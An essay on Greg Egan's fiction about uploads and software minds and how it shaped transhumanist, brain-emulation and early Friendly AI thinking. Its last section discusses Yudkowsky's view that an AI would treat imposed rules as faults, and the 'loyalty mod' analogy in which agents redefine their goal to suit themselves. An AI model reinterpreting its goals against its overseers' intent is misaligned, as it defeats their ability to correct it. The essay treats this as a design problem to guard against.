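# The influence of Greg Egan's fiction on transhumanist, upload and AI safety thinking

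## Egan's stories of software minds

Greg Egan is an Australian science fiction writer, born in Perth in 1961. He earned a degree in mathematics and worked as a programmer, mostly supporting medical research, as he told Farr in the *Piffle interview* (1997), and became a full-time writer in 1992. His best-known novels include *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997), whose characters live as software inside computers. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Egan, Greg* places him beside Ted Chiang as perhaps the most rigorous speculative author in the genre. His committed readers included people who hoped to do in real life what his characters do. Among them were transhumanists, writers on the future of mind uploading, and founders of the Friendly AI movement, an early effort to design a superintelligent machine that would reliably act for human benefit.

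Uploading, which researchers also call whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person as software. A reader in the early 1990s might have met the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), where the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that reads a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation. Transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death, was small then. Its liveliest circle, the Extropians, had a magazine and an email list, and treated uploading as one of several serious ways to avoid death.

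Egan's stories of software minds rest on a premise that philosophers had already proposed. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by the role it plays among inputs, outputs and other mental states, so a computer whose states played the same roles would have the same mind. Egan shares that view. In 1998 he told Carlos Pavón, of the Spanish magazine *Gigamesh*, that computers with a human being's built-in tools, flexibility and education would be as conscious as any human being, though developing them might take a century or more.

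### The jewel

Egan's simplest software mind learns to imitate a brain, without any scan. In his story "Learning to Be Me" (1990), everyone carries a small computer in the skull, the Ndoli Device or "jewel", which receives the same sensory input as the brain. A supervising mechanism called the teacher compares the jewel with the brain and corrects the jewel wherever they differ. Personal Anthology's *'Learning to Be Me' by Greg Egan* (2025) describes a backup that the system resets whenever its thoughts differ from the brain's. After years of correction, the jewel matches the brain closely enough for the "switch", in which surgeons remove and discard the brain and give the jewel control of the body.

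The companion story "Closer" (1992) describes the jewel in more technical detail. It is a neural-net computer, implanted shortly after birth, that copies the brain down to individual neurons, and most people switch to it at eighteen. Because the device learns to imitate the brain, its makers didn't need a deep understanding of the brain's higher-level structures.

As a boy, the narrator of "Learning to Be Me" talks himself out of worrying about whether he is the brain or the jewel. As long as the teacher keeps them in step, he reasons, "there was only one person, one identity, one consciousness", and that person happens to have a spare, as people have two kidneys. The argument is decent, but it depends entirely on the teacher, which later fails. One day the narrator finds that his body has stopped obeying him. He works out that he is the jewel, that the teacher is no longer correcting him,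 and that the brain is still running the body and knows nothing about him. The brain goes ahead with the switch. Surgeons destroy it, the narrator takes over the body, and nobody around him notices anything wrong.

That ending undermines the obvious test of whether the procedure works, which is to ask patients afterwards whether they feel like themselves. They would say yes even if the operation had killed someone.

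### Copies

In *Permutation City*, uploading takes a single scan rather than years of imitation. A clinic maps the whole body, and software rebuilds it as a Copy, Egan's word for an uploaded person. In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe for *noise!*, Egan admitted that the novel glosses over the difficulties. A real scanner would have to find the trillions of connections between billions of neurons and measure the strength of each, and might also have to record which genes were active in every cell. He thought scanning could arrive fifty years after computers able to run a Copy.

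The software in the novel's prologue models the Copy's neurons in the greatest detail, including whatever caffeine receptors the original had, and simplifies nearly everything else. It traces light rays backwards from the Copy's retinas to determine what it needs to draw, so a Bosch painting behind his back is reduced to one grey rectangle. The pedestrians outside his building are a recording, so an old woman doesn't slow down when he rides on her back.

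The Copy is the fifth that Paul Durham has made of himself. Ninety-eight per cent of Copies are made from the very old and the terminally ill, and fifteen per cent of those made as a last resort decide on waking that they cannot face living this way. Among Copies of the young and healthy, the figure so far is one hundred per cent. A Copy has a menu option to "bale out", which exists because of technical software standards rather than rights, since a Copy is not legally human. The Durham outside the simulation has disabled it.

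A Copy's brain runs at least seventeen times slower than a living one. At that speed, a year in the outside world passes in about three weeks of the Copy's experience. Relatives who want a proper conversation have to slow their own minds to match. A five-hour visit then takes 85 hours, which fits Durham's complaint that seeing great-grandfather burns up half a week of your life. When the flesh-and-blood Durham speaks, the Copy hears a squeak and then a replay four octaves lower, which roughly matches the slowdown because four octaves is a factor of sixteen.

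Only rich Copies can run at the top speed, which is seventeen times slower than real time. People in the novel trade computing power on a world market, the QIPS Exchange (for quadrillions of instructions per second), and the price moves with demand. Wealthy Copies own dedicated hardware through trust funds. Poorer ones live on the interest from their savings, and their programs move around the world to wherever processors are cheapest that day. A Copy who can afford only a tenth of the top speed lives through about two subjective days a year. Hardly anyone will employ a person that slow, so his income cannot grow. If the price rises beyond his means, his program stops without anyone having to decide to kill him, and it is stored as a snapshot until computing gets cheaper.

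*Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), a study in *Science Fiction Studies*, uses the novel's phrase "economics of ontology" for this arrangement, in which a Copy's existence depends on financial transactions. Copies who want company go to Slow Clubs, where everyone agrees to run at the pace of the slowest member. Others, known as Solipsist Nation, give up on the outside world. Peer, a Copy in the slums who rewrites his own interests so that carving table legs can absorb him, says that running at one instruction per millennium would make no difference. He has a point if he never looks at an outside clock, and dust theory starts from the same idea.

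### The dust

Durham has his Copy count to ten while he tampers with the computation. He has the computer calculate the Copy's states at coarser and coarser intervals. He scatters the work across machines far apart. Then he changes the order, so that the computer produces the last state of a ten-second stretch first and works backwards through the rest. Every time, the Copy counts to ten and notices nothing. Durham's reasoning from there goes roughly like this:

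1. The Copy's experience does not depend on when, where or in what order a computer produces its states.
2. Whatever joins those states into one stream must therefore lie in the states themselves, each of which contains memories of the one before.
3. If so, the states need no computer. Any events anywhere will do, provided that under some description they fit the pattern.
4. The universe holds enough scattered events, the "dust", to fit every such pattern.
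5. A Copy therefore goes on existing after someone switches off its program, because the rest of its life is already there in the dust.

Taken to its conclusion, this removes space and time as well. Farnell quotes "Dust", the 1992 story that Egan expanded into the novel, which describes a universe with "No space, no time; just a set of random events", from which each observer picks out an orderly world. Durham acts on the theory. He sells rich Copies a refuge that will never slow down or shut down. He builds it as a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule) designed to grow forever, runs it for a minute or two, and deletes it. Inside the refuge, thousands of years pass. It also contains the Autoverse, a toy chemistry in which intelligent, insect-like beings evolve. They develop a theory of their world that has no place for a creator, and the Copies' city falls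 apart because that theory overrides the rules it runs on.

Yee (1995), reviewing *Permutation City*, thought it hard to deny that a complete simulation of a human being would be human in some sense, and saw that "disconcerting results" follow for anyone who grants it. Durham's experiments add very little evidence, because the Copy's final state follows from its initial state and the program, so it would report a normal count to ten whatever Durham did in between. Egan concedes in *The Dust Theory*, a set of questions and answers that he put on his website in 2007, that the experiments "prove nothing".

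The backwards run also could not happen as he describes it. *Dust*, a page of objections on a University of York website, objects that a computer cannot produce a final brain state, complete with memories, without first working through the states that lead to it. Egan agrees that this is almost certainly true. He suggests that the computer could work through the ten seconds in some obscure encoding, then write out the results in the ordinary format in any order. But the computer would then have already gone through the ten seconds in the right order, and the Copy may have had its experience at that point.

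The worst gap is at step 3. In all of Durham's trials a machine computes each state from another, so cause and effect connect the states, however oddly they are arranged, but nothing connects them in the dust. The philosopher David Chalmers raises this problem in a January 2022 interview, Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality Virtual Worlds and the Problems of Philosophy*. He compares Egan's idea with two older ones, Hilary Putnam's suggestion that a rock could implement complex computations and John Searle's that his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Both rely on the thought that, with enough ingenuity, you can map the parts of a program onto the parts of anything. Chalmers answers that a system running a program must also be one that would have behaved correctly in cases that never came up. A pocket calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 3 would have shown 6 for 2 +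 4, whereas a mapping made afterwards from a rock to a calculation covers only what actually happened.

Chalmers and Egan argued about this by email, and Egan defended his own theory of causation. In his published answer, Egan writes that the whole point of dust theory is that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. If that is right, what Chalmers asks for does not exist even in brains.

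The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rebuilt the argument in eight steps in *The Dust Hypothesis* (2009), is less sure than Chalmers that requiring causal connections defeats it. Suppose something destroys you and, by pure chance, an exact duplicate of you appears elsewhere at the same instant. Schwitzgebel is inclined to think that your stream of experience would continue in the duplicate, although nothing about you caused it to appear. He would sooner resist the argument at other points, either by denying that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind, as Searle does, or by doubting the cosmological claim that the universe is big and varied enough to contain all the required states outside ordinary brains.

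Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument about rocks and walls, because the computation attributed to them comes entirely from the person drawing up the mapping. But his requirement has the odd consequence that whether you are conscious now would depend partly on what your brain would have done in situations that never arose.

Another objection accepts the whole argument for dust theory but finds that its conclusion conflicts with what we observe. In *Re: Permutation City* (2000), a message to the Extropians' email list, Smith pointed out that most worlds in the dust would be random sequences of events with no physical laws. If all these worlds exist, the chance of finding yourself in a consistent one is tiny, but we do live in one. Egan gives the same reason for his own disbelief. Observers need a certain amount of order around them to last, but the actual universe has far more than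 that, with simple laws that appear to hold everywhere. If dust theory were true, he writes, observers surrounded by chaos should outnumber us by billions to one.

A contributor to *Getting Over Dust Theory*, a discussion on the community blog LessWrong, suggests in reply that lawful worlds might contain a higher density of observers, but nobody has shown that they do. The objection has a gap too, since "billions to one" assumes some way of counting arrangements, and the theory does not provide one. Even so, the objection rightly places the burden on believers in the theory to explain why the world stays orderly. The LessWrong discussion also includes the more practical view that we cannot interact with minds scattered across spacetime, so we may as well ignore them.

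Egan says he takes the dust theory "not very seriously", though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He wrote the collapse of the city to dramatise his dissatisfaction with the theory. He feels that the world is more coherent than the theory requires and that something else must be going on. In 2009 he added a correction from the mathematician Yair Glasner. Durham starts his automaton in a "Garden of Eden" state, one that no earlier state could have produced, so that anyone inside could trace history back to a single possible beginning. But under a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill, an automaton has such states only if two different states can lead to the same successor. Tracing history backwards is therefore ambiguous, so Durham's proof of his own sanity fails.

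### Diaspora

*Diaspora* opens in 2975, when most of humanity's descendants have been software for nine centuries and consider it normal. They are citizens of polises, communities that run on hidden, well-protected hardware. Some conscious software prefers robot bodies, and a minority of "fleshers" remain biological. Unlike the uploads in *Permutation City*, who must pay for computing time and run slower than biological people, polis citizens think about 800 times faster, so one real day gives them more than two subjective years.

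The first chapter, which Egan also published separately as *Orphanogenesis* (1997), describes the creation of a mind that isn't copied from anyone. Every citizen born in Konishi polis grows from a mind seed, a string of a billion six-bit instruction codes. This is about as much information as a human genome holds, and the founders translated the first seeds from DNA. At many positions in the string, the safe codes are known. At others, the conceptory, the software in charge, has only ever tried one code. It usually can't predict what a new code will do without running every computation the altered seed would run, which amounts to creating the mind. So it occasionally makes an orphan, a citizen without parents, by choosing the known traits at random and trying new codes at a thousand of the other positions.

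Egan describes the growth step by step. Copies of the seed spread through a block of memory and read different instructions depending on the local pattern, much as cells in an embryo turn into different tissues. Networks form, random pulses run through them, and connections that don't carry pulses in sync disappear. The young mind then browses a library, with novelty and repetition competing for its attention, and builds symbols for lions, circles and people. It has language and short-term memory before it knows that it exists.

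The orphan gets that idea from being around others. It meets three citizens and notices a fourth, whose movements it can always predict. To understand the others, it builds small models of what each one believes and wants, including their beliefs about each other. After the orphan misjudges a stunt in front of a crowd, a friend asks it why another citizen, Inoshiro, thinks it did that, and it answers that it doesn't know. It can be certain only of the thoughts of the fourth citizen, Yatima. The model of Yatima's mind then merges with the mind that contains it, and Yatima says, "I know what I'm thinking."

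At its 5,023rd inspection, the conceptory finds that the mind meets the polis's definition of self-awareness. Until then, the conceptory could have stopped the process at any sign of damage. From then on, nobody may alter Yatima without Yatima's consent, even to cure madness, and the lowest level of the operating system enforces this rule. Because Yatima has no original, there can be no worry, as there is with the jewel and the Copies, about whether the software is still the same person.

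In *Diaspora*, citizens can choose to install "outlooks", packages that fix selected moods and values. After a gamma-ray burst from two colliding neutron stars kills most of the fleshers, Inoshiro, who tried to save them, installs an outlook that removes all concern for the physical world. The outlook's beliefs reinforce themselves, and Yatima cannot argue Inoshiro out of them.

### What Egan intended, and what would count as influence

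Egan told Russell Blackford in a 2009 interview for *Aurealis* that 1980s cyberpunk had bored him by using virtual reality and artificial intelligence as scenery for weak noir plots, and that he wrote "Dust" to take the implications of being software as seriously as he could. He said he would not want to repeat all of the story's metaphysics, but the ways software people could edit and copy themselves still seemed to him "logically unavoidable". He had told O'Keeffe earlier that in *Diaspora* he wanted to show life as software through the eyes of an insider who finds it normal, without characters who have an existential crisis every five minutes.

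Egan told David Conyers of the magazine *Albedo One* in 2009 that he almost never tries to map out the future. He said it might be absurd to imagine uploaded minds travelling between the stars in a hundred years, but he found it equally absurd that people could flourish for ten thousand years and never achieve uploading or something better. He also came to think he had let his characters off too lightly over the evolution of intelligent life in the Autoverse, which would mean billions of sentient creatures struggling and dying. He now says that anyone who did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", a judgement that also informs his later story "Crystal Nights".

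Egan guessed in 1998 that a few of his readers might think these questions through some years sooner than they would have otherwise, and called this "a tiny, tiny effect". In 2009, Blackford told Egan that he had become something of an icon for the international transhumanist movement. Both could be true, since people can admire a writer without changing their minds.

The best evidence that a story shaped someone's thinking is their own testimony, preferably saying which idea it influenced and when. People misremember their reading and enjoy crediting books they love, but nobody else is better placed to know. Citation is weaker evidence, because it shows that a writer knew the fiction but not whether they would have reached the same idea without it. Schwitzgebel named the Dust Hypothesis after Egan's, yet he ties several of the steps to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and to the majority view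 in philosophy of mind, so the novel may have given him the conclusion or only the name.

Resemblance between two works is the weakest grade of evidence for influence, because both may draw on the same earlier ideas. Egan ends his page on dust theory by recommending Moravec's essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, which a reader had shown him and whose ideas he calls essentially identical to his own. The essay dates from 1998, four years after *Permutation City*, so the novel could have influenced it, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

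## Use of the fiction in work on uploads and simulated worlds

The economist Robin Hanson has spent decades working out how people who live as software would earn a living. The dates and his own references suggest that he didn't borrow from *Permutation City*, although his subject overlaps heavily with the novel's.

### Hanson's ems and Egan's Copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asks what would happen if people learned to scan and run human brains before they learned to write an artificial intelligence from scratch. He published the essay in the Extropians' magazine and dated it 8 March 1994, the year *Permutation City* came out. He points to Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991) for a fictional account of modelling a brain. He thanks Moravec and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, among others, for comments on drafts, and says that many of the discussions behind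 the essay took place on the Extropians' email list. Egan had published "Dust" in 1992, so Hanson could have known it, but he does not mention Egan.

Hanson's main argument is about copying. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend her the money for hardware to run a copy of herself, and she accepts if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. The copy can start work at once, without a childhood or law school. She, or any other upload who reasons as she does, keeps accepting such offers until the extra lawyers have pushed wages down to the lowest level at which at least one of them still thinks a copy's life worthwhile. By then many of the old contract lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working may be copies of one woman.

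Most people might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few willing people could supply the whole market. Lenders would also seek them out, since they are the most likely to repay. Hanson therefore expects uploads' values to shift quickly towards those of the few who are content to live even when life is hard or short.

Twenty-two years later he expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is Hanson's word for a brain emulation. The typical em is a "kilo-em", which runs at a thousand times human speed and so experiences a day in about a minute and a half. The richest Copy in *Permutation City* runs seventeen times slower than a biological person, so a subjective day takes seventeen days. In that time a kilo-em lives through about 46 years. The table compares these speeds with four others, including that of a retired em discussed below.

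| Software person | Speed compared with a human | Real time for one subjective day | Subjective time in one real year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired em (Alexander's example) | 1/1,000 | 2.7 years | 9 hours |
| Poor Copy, at a tenth of top speed | 1/170 | 170 days | 2 days |
| Richest Copy | 1/17 | 17 days | 3 weeks |
| Upload in Hanson's 1994 example | 260 | 5.5 minutes | 260 years |
| Citizen in *Diaspora* | 800 | 1.8 minutes | 800 years |
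| Typical em | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 1,000 years |

The difference comes from what each writer assumes about hardware. In *Permutation City* computing is scarce, and even the richest Copy can't run faster than a seventeenth of human speed. Hanson assumes that hardware is cheap and that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from at least a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A kilo-em then costs a thousand times as much per hour as an em at human speed but finishes a job in a thousandth of the time, so the job costs the same. Employers can therefore choose a speed for other reasons, such as who needs to talk to whom. Two kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. At that distance a signal makes the round trip in about a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second.

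These assumptions have opposite effects on wages. A Copy who needs most of a week to do eight hours of work cannot compete with a biological worker, so hardly anyone hires Copies and they live on what they already own. An em does the same work faster and for less, so biological workers lose their jobs. Once companies have scanned about a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware.

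Copying matters economically in Hanson's world but not in *Permutation City*, where Durham makes five Copies of himself for an experiment. For ems, copying is the normal way to fill a vacancy. Many copies are "spurs" that last only a few hours, splitting off at the start of a working day and ending when it does. Hanson expects ems to think of this as losing a few hours of memory. His 1994 essay compared it to forgetting a party because you were too drunk. In Egan's novel, Copies of the young and healthy cannot bear waking up as software. Hanson's ems don't react this way because anyone who did would not get copied.

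The economies of Egan's Copies and Hanson's ems are both very unequal, but in different ways. A Copy's wealth determines how fast it runs and whether it runs at all. Ems in paid work earn about the same, but most of the wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Faster ems have higher status, and Hanson suggests that cities may divide into districts by speed, whereas Copies who run at different speeds mix in Slow Clubs. Biological people in Hanson's world do well if they own shares in the em economy. In 1994 he advised his readers to prepare by putting money into mutual funds and real estate.

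The citizens of *Diaspora* are almost as fast as kilo-ems but have no such labour market. Cheap, fast hardware therefore isn't enough to produce Hanson's result. People must also be free to copy themselves for profit, and someone must need the work done. Hanson says he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He grants that strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent the fall in wages, though he thinks enforcing them would take a great deal of surveillance.

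In 1998 Egan guessed that scanning might arrive fifty years after computers able to run a Copy. That fits Hanson's world better than it fits *Permutation City*, because hardware would have fifty years to get cheaper before anyone was uploaded, and the first uploads could be fast. Hanson had considered that case in 1994. He thought it would make the change more sudden and give the first few people to upload a large advantage, because they would gain experience quickly and billions of copies of them might fill almost every job before anyone else was uploaded.

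*The Age of Em* and *Permutation City* are most alike in their treatment of uploads who can't afford to run at full speed. In his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates an em's retirement with invented prices. Suppose running at human speed costs $100 a year and the em has saved $10. Invested at one per cent, the $10 earns ten cents a year, which rents enough hardware to run at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. The em experiences about one subjective week every twenty years, and after a few subjective minutes somebody will probably have bombed the data centre. Poorer Copies in *Permutation City* also live on interest and depend on a world that moves much faster than they do.

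Hanson could easily have reached this idea without Egan. Anyone who assumes that a mind can run at any speed, and that somebody has to pay for the computer, will soon think of poor people who live slowly on their savings. The same is true of backups, which both writers include. Egan told Blackford in 2009 that he considers the point "non-negotiable", because people who become software will obviously make them. If he is right, Hanson did not need to get the idea from fiction. The only evidence of borrowing here is the resemblance, and Hanson's 1994 references are to other sources.

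### What transhumanists recommended

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later wrote a technical study of whole brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was an early reader of Egan and active on the Extropians' list in the 1990s. In February 1998, when someone on the list asked for fiction about posthumans, Sandberg's reply began with *Permutation City* and *Diaspora*. That August he recommended five of Egan's books as worth reading "from a transhumanist point of view". He wrote that some people found Egan dry, but that Egan's ideas were "wonderfully up-to date". Sandberg's website, the *Transhuman Page*, listed the same five books with their relevant themes, including identity, uploading and modification of the mind.

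These messages brought Egan's fiction to the attention of people who were seriously discussing uploading, and Sandberg, who recommended it, later did research on the subject. This is better evidence of influence than resemblance alone. But Sandberg does not say that he got any particular idea from Egan, and "up-to date" suggests that he admired Egan for keeping up with ideas that were already circulating.

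In his later *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg calls the book the first thorough treatment of what uploading would mean for a society, although he had been recommending *Permutation City* for years. He mentions Egan only to compare Hanson's book with *Quarantine*, which he describes as the kind of first novel into which an author puts every idea he has saved up. Sandberg may undervalue the economics in *Permutation City*, which is quite detailed for a novel. Still, he knew both writers' work well and did not present one as the source of the other.

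By 2003 leading transhumanists, including Bostrom, counted Egan among the science fiction writers who had explored the movement's ideas and helped to spread them. Their list also included Arthur C. Clarke, Stanisław Lem, Bruce Sterling and Vinge. Such lists were not always selective. The website Nanotechnology Now included *Quarantine* and *Permutation City* in its reading list, along with Tom Clancy's *Net Force* and the published script of *The Matrix*.

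Contributors to Orion's Arm, a collaborative website that presents a detailed fictional history of the far future, explicitly acknowledge Egan's influence. The site's *Acknowledgements* credit him for "all works", a phrase otherwise used only for the novelist Alastair Reynolds. They cite "various important themes, especially involving virtuals", meaning minds and worlds that exist as software, and his example of very rigorous science fiction. The contributors are describing their own debt to Egan, though the idea they name is broad. They also say that the project would never have existed without Vinge, a claim they don't make for Egan. Sandberg contributed to Orion's Arm too, so this evidence again involves the same small group of people.

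*Books by Greg Egan*, a page on the website Five Books, collects later recommendations from outside that group. The site asks experts to choose books on their subject. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, picked *Diaspora* as one of five books on "big history", the study of the past on the scale of the Earth and the universe. The other four were non-fiction. The novelist Calum Chace, choosing books on artificial intelligence, thinks Egan has written better about it than any other writer because he takes it seriously. He adds that Egan is well known among people who think about such things but almost unknown elsewhere.

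Chace also says that the rich uploads in *Permutation City* run in real time, but even the richest run seventeen times slower than that. The error is small, but it concerns the novel's main economic fact, and someone who based a forecast on Chace's version would get the job market wrong.

### Tegmark, Bostrom and the question of who came first

Some of Egan's fans credit him with anticipating two well-known ideas about the nature of reality, one from the physicist Max Tegmark and the other from Bostrom. The case is better for Tegmark's. In a 1998 paper, Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. On this view, as in dust theory, a world needs nobody to build it or run it. But Durham's theory needs enough scattered events to fit every possible pattern, while Tegmark's needs no events, because a structure exists simply by being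 mathematically consistent. Both theories have to explain why our world is so orderly.

Egan published something similar to Tegmark's theory in "Dust" and *Permutation City*, six and four years before Tegmark's 1998 paper. Tegmark knew the novel by 2003, when he cited it in an article on parallel universes. But showing that Egan influenced the theory would require evidence that Tegmark read him before 1998, which the citation doesn't provide.

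Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, has less in common with Egan's fiction. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation ourselves. His reasoning was that if simulated people with experiences like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated people who have them, we should bet that we are simulated too.

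A Copy in *Permutation City* knows it is in a simulation, and Durham's theory concerns what happens after someone turns the simulation off. Durham does not argue from the number of simulated people. In his case against dust theory, Egan does count observers much as Bostrom's paper does, but he published it in 2007, after that paper.

Egan has a reasonable claim to priority over Tegmark but a poor one over Bostrom. He was also not the first to write about simulated worlds. When Blackford asked what had led him to write about personal identity, Egan named Philip K. Dick and Stanisław Lem among the writers who had introduced him to such themes as a teenager. Bostrom certainly knew of Egan by the time his simulation argument appeared, but he could have learned about simulated people from Moravec or from one of many other novels.

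### Software that chooses its values, and software that suffers

Philosophers have found other uses for Egan's fiction. The clearest example is Schwitzgebel, who named the Dust Hypothesis after Egan and recommends *Diaspora* for its treatment of what people would do if they could edit their own values. The novel's citizens don't need jobs, and they can decide to love mathematics for a while, or adopt a whole worldview and later drop it. Schwitzgebel thinks they face, in "its purest form", the existentialists' question of how to live when nothing settles the matter for you. Ordinary people can fall back on what they happen to want, but a citizen who can change what it wants needs another reason to choose one life over another, and it is hard to see where that reason would come from.

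Hanson gives a very different answer about what software people would value. His ems compete for work, so employers and lenders in effect choose the ems' values by paying for copies of people who are happy to work most of the time. Peer, the Copy who takes to carving table legs, has found a cheap way to be content while poor. Software people's freedom to choose their values would probably depend a good deal on whether they had to pay for their own computers.

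Egan raised a more practical problem in 1998, when he told O'Keeffe he was fairly sure somebody would create conscious software in his lifetime. It might be something as modest as a complete simulation of a lizard in a virtual environment, and people might disagree about whether it was conscious, as they do about animals. He worried that we might make such software unknowingly and put it through "a lot of suffering without even realising it". He said it would be a horrible irony if scientists replaced animal experiments with computer simulations and some of the simulations felt as much pain as any lab rat, though he thought we were still a very long way from that point.

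We might not notice a simulated animal's suffering, because the animal would behave like the real one whether or not it felt anything. Researchers who had built it to replace a lab rat would expect it to squeal, and would have no particular reason to take the squealing as evidence of pain.

Sandberg later took up the same problem as an academic. He wrote a paper and a piece for *New Scientist* on the ethics of brain emulation, and in notes published with his review of Hanson he asks neuroscientists not to assume that a simulation cannot feel anything. He thinks they are likely to assume it anyway, because treating simulations as morally irrelevant saves work and avoids arguments at planning meetings, and once people have put something in that category they have a motive to keep it there. He also does not think that a simulation's size is a good guide to whether it can feel anything. One of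 the models that worries him is the scientist Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, which had only 21 neurons in each region but connected many brain regions into something like a whole organism. Much larger simulations of a generic piece of cortex did not do this.

Egan quite plausibly influenced Sandberg, whose concern is very close to his and includes the same comparison with laboratory animals. Sandberg was also recommending Egan's books in the year Egan gave the interview. But he does not credit Egan with the idea, and the writers he discusses are philosophers, including Jeremy Bentham, who argued that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer. Someone who accepts Bentham's principle and thinks software could be conscious could easily arrive at the same concern without reading Egan. Sandberg is unsure whether a being must have experiences to matter morally. Because consciousness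 is so poorly understood, he advises finding out more where possible and meanwhile not doing things to simulated brains that we might later regret.

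## Egan's fiction in early Friendly AI work and on LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky left much clearer testimony about Egan than Hanson or Sandberg did. He is a self-taught American AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a Friendly AI. His 278-page *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) explained how he thought this could be done. He expected a seed AI, one that can rewrite itself so that each version improves the next, to pass human ability and keep improving, very possibly within hours. He thought it could then do almost anything with the physical world, so the outcome would depend on its goals.

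### The loyalty mod

Yudkowsky's appendix lists ten works of fiction with plots that bear on Friendly AI, starting with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, then *Diaspora* and *Quarantine*. He recommends *Diaspora* mainly for "dissipating future shock", and warns that it contains no transhumans, meaning minds substantially more capable than ours. He is more enthusiastic about *Quarantine* (1992), which he calls an "excellent novel all 'round" and praises for its fair treatment of mind control through neurotechnology.

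People in *Quarantine* buy "mods" that rewire parts of their brains. Nick, a private detective, has one that suppresses his emotions on the job and another that makes him feel as if his dead wife were still with him. While he is searching for a woman who vanished from a psychiatric institution, the organisation that took her, the Ensemble, captures him and installs a loyalty mod. From then on he sincerely believes in the Ensemble's goals rather than obeying out of fear, and he can reason as well as before.

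Nick later meets other people with the same mod, who call themselves the Canon and have found a way around it. The mod makes them loyal to the Ensemble but does not specify what the Ensemble is. They reason that nobody can be more loyal than people whose brains compel them to be, so they are the proper judges of what the true Ensemble is and wants. Out of loyalty, they then get Nick to steal the organisation's most important invention.

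Yudkowsky was arguing at the time against what he called Asimov Laws, after the rules that bind the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought an AI would see a rule that conflicted with its other goals as a fault. The programmers would have to add an inhibition to protect the rule, then more inhibitions to protect that one, until every improvement in the AI's reasoning threatened the inhibitions. He wanted an AI that was Friendly because it wanted to be. It would be free to change its goals but would choose not to, much as Gandhi could have chosen to become evil but didn't, because people would have been hurt.

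The loyalty mod does not fit this argument perfectly. Nick really does want to serve the Ensemble, so in one sense he has what Yudkowsky hoped to give an AI. The mod fails because nobody defined the Ensemble, and the people who have the mod define it to suit themselves. Yudkowsky's design guards against roughly this. The AI should treat its real goal as something outside itself, which its current description may get wrong, and should treat what the programmers tell it as evidence about that goal. The Canon's members do the opposite when they decide that the Ensemble is whatever they conclude it is.

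*Quarantine* is a good illustration of Yudkowsky's problem, but he doesn't credit Egan with showing it to him. He points readers to a book on Taoism by the logician Raymond Smullyan for the contrast between imposed goals and an AI's own nature.

### The right to go mad

*Diaspora*'s influence on him is more definite. He quotes a passage about Konishi's rule against altering citizens without their consent, and writes that it "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity", his word for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Under that rule, a citizen who goes insane could spend a "teratau", about 27,000 years of subjective time, in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose death. Egan's narrator calls this the price of autonomy, "an inalienable right to madness and suffering".

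Yudkowsky then reprints the passage with his own objections in brackets. He asks how the polis defines self-awareness and consent, why nobody saw the madness coming, and why the citizen hadn't authorised treatment in advance. A LessWrong member later described the passage as a "That shouldn't happen" quote rather than a "What a good idea" one.

Yudkowsky kept Konishi's rule but objected to the way the polis applied it. He thought a Friendly AI would most likely lead to the "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Killing, harming or altering people without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics, which extends Konishi's rule to everything. Yudkowsky recommends *Diaspora*, "or at least *Permutation City*", for a concrete picture of life under such a system, though he says he thinks most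 of *Diaspora* is wrong.

Yudkowsky disagrees mainly with the novel's politics. *Diaspora* has many independent polises, all peaceful, and he does not believe the peace would last. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor is enough to start a war. If defence is easier, the rulers of a polis could create trillions of people and torture them, and no outsider could stop it. He also doubts that such an arrangement could arise from the present world. If every seed AI founded its own polis, with whatever values its makers gave it, most might turn out well, but eventually one would be aggressive and would consume everyone not protected by another superintelligence. He argues that a single system underneath all the polises would prevent both the war and the torture.

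The card argument is also a problem for the Sysop idea. Many polises mean many chances of a bad AI, but a single AI in charge of everything has to be good on the first draw, because nothing could stop it afterwards. Yudkowsky accepted that the builders would have to get it right the first time, which is largely why he wrote the document. He treated the Sysop as a prediction that the AI itself would have to check, and said he would have no reason to expect one if somebody showed that the two dangers weren't real or that a Sysop wouldn't help.

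In a footnote, Yudkowsky addresses the poverty that Hanson predicted for uploads. People who can copy themselves at will could breed "into abject poverty" within seconds. He proposes giving everyone alive at the time an equal share of the solar system, and requiring anyone who makes a new person to give that person enough computing power to live on. Copies in *Permutation City* who can't pay for their processors have no such protection.

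In another footnote, he says that *Diaspora* contains only one truly tragic figure, Inoshiro, and that it took him over a year to work out who it was. Inoshiro is a harder case for a consent-based rule than the citizen who goes mad, because Inoshiro chose to install an outlook and afterwards has no wish to remove it. Advance authorisation would help only if Inoshiro had thought to give it.

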